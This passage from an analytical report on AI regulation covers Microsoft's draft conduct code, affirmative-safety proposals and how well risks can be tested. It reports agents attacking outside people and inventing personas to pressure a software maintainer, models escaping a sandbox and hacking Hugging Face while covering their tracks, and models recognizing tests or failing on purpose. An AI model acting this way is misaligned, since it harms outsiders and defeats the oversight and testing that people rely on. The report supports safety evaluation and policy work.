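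- It should have no more access to a computer system than it needs, and must make lasting operations visible before it carries them out.
- Text from files, websites, tools and other AI systems has no authority over it by default.

The code ranks above the policies of the business that deploys the model, which rank above the user's preferences. If a model can finish a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

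A company might have an MAI model move its customer records to a new database overnight, with instructions to stop at 6 a.m. At 6 a.m., a tenth of the records are still in the old database, and the model predicts that it needs 20 more minutes. Under the draft, the model must stop and wait for someone to authorize more work, even though the company will open for business with its records in two places. This would be true even if a manager had told it beforehand to finish "whatever happens", because the code takes precedence over the manager's instructions, unless that instruction counted as part of the agreed stopping condition.

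Other questions need judgment. A model told to stop might have to undo its last step to keep a record from being corrupted, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as continuing. If it replies to a manager's order by saying that stopping now will lose data, it is presumably giving useful information, but if it gives the same reply five times, it may be resisting. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for small violations, and careful engineers could disagree about which ones are small. Microsoft also prohibits offensive cyber operations, but a security team that attacks its own network to find weaknesses uses many of the same techniques as a criminal.

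Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) mentions two questions that Microsoft deliberately left open and asked for comments on: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. The company was much more definite about the status of AI. It asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, whereas Anthropic, in a similar document for its Claude models, calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could become sentient. These are philosophical commitments, so companies that agreed on every capability score could still write opposite principles about them.

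Recent events did influence Microsoft's principles. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, told Reuters that the discussion had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. He called the attack "a warning shot". But by mid-September Microsoft had been preparing the draft for five to six months, so work on it began before the attack. This is a point in favor of starting from principles, because Microsoft could see a reason to forbid agents from covering their tracks without first seeing them do it.

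So far the code is a statement of intent. Microsoft isn't training models on it yet, but a revised version, due toward the end of 2026, is supposed to guide development from 2027. Hennis notes that the code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts or change anyone's legal obligations, and that Microsoft calls it a north star rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today. Hennis also points out that some clauses are specific enough to test. For example, a customer could give a model a stopping condition and check whether it stops, which would show whether Microsoft had kept to its own principle.

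Suleyman has made a broader promise that would be much harder to check. In December 2025, he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Someone has to decide when a system has that potential, and on what evidence. If Microsoft waits for a test to show that potential, the promise becomes an if-then commitment.

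### Making the developer prove that a system is safe

A rule can presume that an AI system is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove that they are keeping risks below limits set by a regulator. If nobody has good evidence either way, the developer would have to wait under this proposal, whereas a capability-grounded rule would let it go ahead, possibly after some required tests.

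Other industries work this way. American regulators require a nuclear reactor's designer to show that the reactor can be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe landing had made the damage seem more acceptable. Feynman argued that a danger nobody fully understood could still cause a catastrophe on the next flight, however many earlier flights had landed safely. Similarly, if a model misbehaves in harmless ways that nobody can explain, its developer cannot assume that future misbehavior will also be harmless.

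Under the proposal, the regulator names the categories of risk and sets a limit for each. Wasil and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons or for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The developer can then offer several kinds of evidence to show that it meets these limits.

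The most familiar kind of evidence is about behavior and comes from tests. It is persuasive only if the tests are numerous and varied. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials with no violations, and the trials would have to resemble real use. People can also misjudge a model's behavior. Sandwiching experiments test for this by having a novice help train a model and an expert then check whether it learned the task or only learned to produce answers that a novice would accept.

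Evidence about a model's internal workings could help when its behavior is ambiguous. Wasil and colleagues imagine two models that give identical answers in a set of situations. One follows instructions, and the other follows them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. A developer would have to tell them apart by examining the computations inside each model. A harder version might use 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. They also discuss evidence about how a developer built its system, including mathematical proofs that the design has certain safety properties, and evidence about the organization, such as its security and its plans for emergencies.

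Developers could not supply much of this evidence when the proposal appeared. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that meaningfully strengthened a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier models were rare. A regulator applying the strictest limits at once would in effect have banned new frontier models. Some supporters would welcome that result because they believe nobody should build a system that cannot be shown to be safe. Supporters who do not want a ban would have to loosen the limits or accept weaker evidence, and would then face the same uncertain estimates that make risk thresholds difficult to use.

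A regulator also has to decide which developers must produce a safety case, since a student's homework project shouldn't need one. The proposal covers high-risk systems, which a regulator would probably identify by training compute or capability. Affirmative safety therefore still needs a threshold, but the threshold can be low because crossing it only means that the developer has to make its case. OpenAI's early precautions for Astra partly followed this approach.

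### Whether principles change what people do

Critics reply that principles cost little to publish and are easy to ignore. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued high-level principles or values for AI by the time he wrote *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics, which doctors do take seriously, and he asked whether they could work equally well for AI. He thought that AI development lacked four things that medicine has:

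- a common aim, with a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has established what good conduct is
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability.

A doctor who breaks the principles of the profession can lose the right to practice. An AI engineer has no license to lose.

An experiment with software developers supports his doubts. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, but observed no effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

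With 168 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect. Their scenarios were also hypothetical, so no one's career or customers were at stake. Still, the result counts against the expectation that a published code will improve decisions by itself, because an instruction to think about the code just before deciding is about as favorable a setting as a code will get. It is much weaker evidence about legal duties, because nobody was going to inspect the participants' work or fine them for a bad decision.

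Evidence about legal duties comes from pollution control. Fourteen US states required factories to review their processes and plan how to reduce toxic pollution, without telling them what to change or how much to cut. This approach is often called management-based regulation, which some scholars treat as another name for principle-based regulation. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared just over 31,000 factories. In the six years after a state adopted such a law, the factories it covered cut their toxic releases more than other factories did and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

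Bennear did not assign the laws at random, and states that adopted them may differ from the rest in other ways. The factories also had to report their releases to a public register, so anyone could see whether pollution was falling. No such register records how close an AI developer came to losing control of a model. The study is good evidence that general duties can change conduct, but the same duty might achieve less where nobody can measure the outcome.

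The principles in a code like Microsoft's are meant to train models as well as guide engineers. In *Specific Versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single general principle works for training. They trained chatbots with feedback from another AI model, which judged answers by a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power, even though the principle doesn't mention power. Longer lists of specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

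A general principle can therefore influence a model in ways its writers did not spell out, an effect the ACM's code did not have on people. But the experiment measured what chatbots said in conversation. An agent working for hours on a difficult task has more occasion to break a rule than a chatbot answering a question about its ambitions, so Microsoft would need to test its code on long tasks with real obstacles.

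### How a principle gets its content

Supporters concede that a written principle may change little by itself, and they rely on institutions to make it effective. A regulator can publish guidance, inspect companies and decide cases, each of which clarifies what the principle requires.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep AI agents under human control. The regulator issues guidance that a named person must be able to stop any agent at any time. One developer installs a stop button, but its agents cause damage over a weekend when nobody is on duty to press it. The regulator rules that a stop button doesn't count as control unless someone is there to use it. Every other developer now knows about this requirement, even though the law didn't specify it and the legislature never had to foresee the problem. Kaplow also recognized that once a decision sets a precedent, a standard works much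 like a rule in later cases.

Britain's experience with financial regulation shows how the process can go wrong. In the 2000s, the Financial Services Authority relied heavily on broad principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Julia Black, a legal scholar, examined the approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) and identified seven paradoxes. Some of them would apply directly to AI:

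- Principles can be general in wording and still precise in meaning, if the regulator and the companies come to share an understanding of them.
- Principles give companies freedom to choose their own methods, but companies that fear punishment may all copy the same cautious method.
- Principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement destroys them, because frightened companies demand detailed rules.
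- Principles can build trust between regulators and companies, but they work only if some trust already exists.

She concluded from finance that the wording of a principle matters less than the relationship between regulators and companies. Regulators have to trust companies to pursue the principle's aim, and companies have to trust regulators not to use hindsight to punish an honest interpretation. The financial crisis severely tested this trust. In March 2009 the Authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles. But British banks also had to follow detailed capital rules, so the crisis doesn't show that more detailed regulation would have saved them.

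AI regulators cannot count on trust at the start if developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They can compensate by having inspectors examine test results, internal records and AI agents' logs directly. An honest developer should also be able to ask in advance whether its plan is good enough, which would make it harder for a company to claim ignorance after an accident.

Case decisions will be a slow source of guidance for frontier AI. Kaplow's model favors general wording where cases are few, but few cases also produce few rulings for others to learn from. The first ruling on a serious failure comes after the failure, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Before anything goes wrong, the regulator would therefore have to write guidance explaining most of what the principles require, and its staff would need to understand the systems nearly as well as the developers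 do.

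## Which risks can be tested now and what the tests have found

Both kinds of rule depend on evidence. A capability threshold has no effect until someone shows that a model has crossed it, and a regulator who enforces a general duty has to judge whether a developer's precautions work. Testers can already supply that evidence for some risks, but nobody has agreed on what a test for the others would look like.

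A testable risk needs a task defined clearly enough that two testers would agree on whether a model had succeeded, such as retrieving a protected file from a simulated network. The score also needs a baseline, such as a skilled person's time or an earlier model's score. Testers must then make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A model with poor tools, or with filters that make it refuse, may fail at something it could do for a determined attacker. The test must also be one that some models could pass and others fail, because otherwise it can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

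Abilities meet these conditions more easily than behavior does. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misbehavior as still at an early stage, because they have to establish what a model will do and not just what it can do.

### Cyberattack

Attackers with a capable model could break into more networks, more cheaply and with less skill. AISI tests single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, with 95 tasks at four difficulty levels. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

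A real attack requires using many such skills in the right order. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that public hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

The Last Ones, the small network that a model first beat in April 2026, takes 32 steps to attack in full. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. A human expert needs about 14 hours, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), a commentary on the AISI data. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May one model had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The same model solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that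 no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a difference of one or two successes between models means very little. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

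| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above roughly 74% under the same conditions. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models on this test, but time and cost still do. AISI had spent five months on the network with help from a security firm, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

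The fall in cost may matter as much as the success rate. In April, Bowley estimated that a successful attack on The Last Ones cost $2,900 to $3,500 with Mythos Preview and $1,750 to $2,625 with a human expert. For the Mythos Preview estimate, he had to assume that its runs resembled an older model's. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a harder network was less than a tenth of his lowest estimate for a human expert.

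The conditions favored the models. Safeguards were disabled, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI listed the same lack of active defenders in its earlier ranges, along with missing defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An attack is easier when the attacker can take 15 hours and set off alerts freely.

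Separate tests by Irregular, a firm that assesses the security risks of AI models, suggest that stealth has improved less than other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every test of finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

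So far, the jump in test scores has not produced an equal jump in attacks. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is some evidence that safeguards and defenses were working, or that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. It does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later.

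These results are strong enough to support a rule that restricts access to a model's most advanced hacking abilities until its safeguards pass a test. AISI also judged that they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results only partly fit OpenAI's definition of that rating, because one part concerns many real-world systems and Zero Energy is one simulated company. They are closer to the other part, on new kinds of attack, because AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

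### Biology

For biological weapons, the main threat is a novice with an AI adviser. Testers use biology questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work as substitutes for making a weapon.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly. Tests like this are easy to run, but in Karnofsky's view they can reassure people only while models fail them.

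Uplift trials test the threat more directly because they measure what people achieve with a model's help. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

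Later trials gave very different results depending on whether people worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline.

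In a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models for eight weeks on safe tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

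The laboratory trial does not rule out uplift from models. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 6%, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised that rate above 20%. A much smaller rise could still matter. The invented example used earlier to derive a threshold set the limit at one percentage point, and detecting a rise that small would take about 2,300 people in each group. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may now give novices better help.

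The evidence supports precautions that are a small burden relative to the possible harm, such as filtering dangerous requests and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It would also support a requirement to repeat laboratory trials with new models. It doesn't yet show that any model has crossed a threshold defined by a novice's chance of making a weapon, because the only large trial of laboratory work found no clear effect and could have missed a moderate one.

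### Automated AI research

AI systems that did most AI research themselves could produce more capable successors faster than anyone could test them or prepare safeguards. Karnofsky also chose this ability as an early warning of others, because a model that can do AI research without help may soon be able to do research in other dangerous fields. He therefore saw less need for a separate tripwire for each field.

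*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures progress by giving people and AI agents the same seven research engineering problems. It includes 71 attempts by 61 human experts. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The models started quickly but gained little from extra hours. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates fast work from sustained work.

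Solving set problems is only part of research, so other researchers measure whether AI makes people faster at their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speed.

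The third measure is how fast a whole laboratory progresses. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile without the company's data.

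Simple arithmetic shows how AI could write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If a share *s* of a project's time goes to work that AI makes *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time spent on a project, and choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take up the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4, times as fast. Instant coding would raise this only slightly. For the project to go five times as fast, AI would have to take over tasks that make up at least 80% of the project's time.

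Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by delivering a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. An outsider can't check this with a benchmark, because it requires records of staff time, computing power and experiments that only the developer has. The current evidence therefore best supports requiring laboratories to measure their own speed-up by a common method and disclose it.

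### Harmful conduct by agents

An AI agent can also cause harm while trying to do what somebody asked. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers had asked seven models to solve simulated networks during the preceding days, in a total of 122 runs. They had given the models access to the open internet and turned off the filters that normally prevent misuse.

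In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

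Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%). This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs did not all go wrong independently. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the test, so these faults don't explain all of the misbehavior.

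AISI then replayed the worst case in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, when they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

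Mythos 5 could usually identify the right conduct when asked and still act against it in the middle of a long task, which matters for rules that rely on interviewing a model or on its written principles. The researchers suspect that training rewards finishing tasks strongly enough to bias the model's reasoning, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

They also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

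| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
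| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The scores have to be read together with the last column. GPT-5.5 never attacked, mostly because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack often. The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behavior was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

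GPT-6 Astra's score is especially hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. In OpenAI's own test, Sol often tried to attack the surrounding security systems and Astra never did, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra did worse than Sol. A company could therefore make either model look safer by choosing which test to report. Until researchers know which situations lead to bad conduct, a single pass mark would be a weak basis for a rule.

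In the other incident of July 2026, which went further, OpenAI's models broke out of their sealed test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the system to probe for software weaknesses, and that the system hacked Hugging Face on its own initiative. This is the breach Suleyman called a warning shot. It shows that such conduct can happen outside a simulation, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

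Searches of past records can help estimate how often incidents occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The result suggests that such events were rare across its tests and training, though the search relied partly on a model of the same family to recognize them.

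Some problems appear only in longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most concerning behavior appeared later, during monitored internal use. A day was too short to reproduce the long, networked tasks that worried the company.

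The incidents are stronger evidence for placing duties on developers and testers than for setting a threshold for models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, Anthropic's models had it by mistake, and OpenAI's broke out. In each case, the people in charge relied too much on the model staying within the task. Live monitoring, stronger isolation and prompt reporting would have helped in all three, and none of these requires a regulator to predict which model will misbehave.

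### Reliability

A model can cause harm simply by giving a confident wrong answer to a doctor, an engineer or a voter. Testers can measure such errors well because they know the right answers and can accept "I don't know" as a response.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from a month earlier, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and Carbon at a lower one, so the conditions were not identical.

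This rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. People can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten gives about six wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about seven. The first model has a much higher hallucination rate but makes slightly fewer mistakes, although its users get less warning when it doesn't know the answer.

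These differences are large enough to support a rule requiring developers to publish both figures, measured under standard conditions. For a sensitive use, such as medical advice, a regulator could also set a maximum error rate on questions from that field. A score on general knowledge questions would be a poor substitute, because a model's ability to identify questions it can't answer correctly may vary greatly between subjects.

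### Testing a safeguard

Testers can also compare results with and without a precaution to see whether it works. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

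The safeguard therefore had a measurable but small effect. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. General skill at programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining gain, and a developer can't filter that out without ruining the product. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, so a further test could measure what it would cost to train the missing knowledge back in.

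A refusal rate can understate the risk from an attacker who tries more than once. Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests in OpenAI's tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For Sol, with its 59% refusal rate, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and the company may block the account before the tenth try. A rule about safeguards should therefore require tests of the whole system, including the monitoring, against persistent attackers, as well as tests of the model's answers to single requests.

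### Risks without an accepted test

Some of the largest harms people fear can't be tested with a task that a model passes or fails. Testers can check whether today's models evade monitoring or resist shutdown, and a model that did either would be a warning about future systems. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, and a full-scale trial of whether people could regain control of a much more capable one might end in a permanent loss of control.

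Concentration of power depends mainly on people and institutions. The same model could help entrench a government where courts are weak but have little effect where they are strong. Researchers could track how much computing power a few companies own, or how many officials a government could replace with AI, but no one has established what level of either would be dangerous.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaced people in those roles, institutions might become less responsive to them even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction. A controlled experiment would be hard to run because it would need a comparable society without AI and perhaps decades of observation. Trends in wages or in how often officials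 overrule AI recommendations could serve as indicators, but people would disagree about whether a change showed lost influence or sensible delegation.

The table ranks the risks by how well current tests meet four conditions: a defined task, a baseline, serious elicitation and a result that could go either way.

| Risk | How testable now | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
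| Unreliable answers | Well | Questions with known answers | Results for each sensitive use |
| Cyberattack | Well for ability, less well for harm | Repeated attacks on simulated networks | Active defenders and data on real attackers |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Expert-level questions and trials with novices | Larger laboratory trials with current models |
| Automated AI research | Partly | Set research problems and developers' own records | A common measure of speed-up that outsiders can check |
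| Harmful conduct by agents | Partly, with results that vary by scenario | Simulated scenarios, incidents and searches of past records | Knowledge of which situations lead to bad conduct |
| Loss of control of future systems | No accepted test | Warning signs in present models | The systems themselves, and a safe way to run a full trial |
| Concentration of power | No accepted test | Indicators such as ownership of computing power | An agreed danger level |
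| Gradual loss of human influence | No accepted test | Long-term social and economic trends | A comparison group and an agreed measure of influence |

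## Whether capability thresholds trigger safeguards when they should

A capability threshold protects people only if testers detect the capability in time and the developer then does what it promised. Both steps can fail. Cyberattack is the risk with the best tests, but even there testers learn much more when a model succeeds than when it fails. AISI knew that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy because it had done so. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, and it may have lacked the skill or needed better tools, more time or more attempts.

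### What clean tests can rule out

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't would require trying every tool, prompt and strategy that a determined user might think of. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not set a limit without building harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

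Statistics can put a number on how much a clean record proves. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone sends a dangerous request, and testers see no failures in *n* independent trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

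| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer still can't rule out 300 failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but a bound of 300 is not very reassuring if each failure could give someone working instructions for a weapon. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 470. A developer that patches the failure can't delete it from the record, since the patch may have fixed only one wording of the request.

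The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers write 100 dangerous requests and send each one 100 times. A safeguard that blocks a request once will usually block it again, so the 10,000 trials provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Real attackers also search for a wording that works instead of choosing requests at random, and they may share what they find. A failure that almost never occurs in testing could therefore become common soon after someone discovers it.

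The same arithmetic favors attackers in tests of ability. If a model fails 100 attempts to break into a network, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000.

### How tests miss an ability

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps, and best-of-N sampling, which collects several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much, but these techniques can make a large difference. A model with a 20% chance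 of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for a hacker, who can usually tell which attempt worked.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change how it behaves. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. GPT-6 Astra called AISI's simulated results fabricated in 89% of runs, but that is a different kind of measure, so the figures don't show a trend. Rates also vary widely between models and scenarios, and counting such remarks misses any model that recognizes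 a test without writing it down.

If a model recognizes 89% of its tests and behaves well in those because it recognizes them, only about 1,100 of 10,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it does not recognize a test. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 300 to about 2,700 per million uses. That bound may still be too low, because the tests the model did not recognize may differ from real use in other ways.

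Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked outsiders in AISI's scenarios partly because it thought no real person would be harmed. In tests of ability, a model could fail on purpose to avoid restrictions. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by shifting every score in the same direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes.

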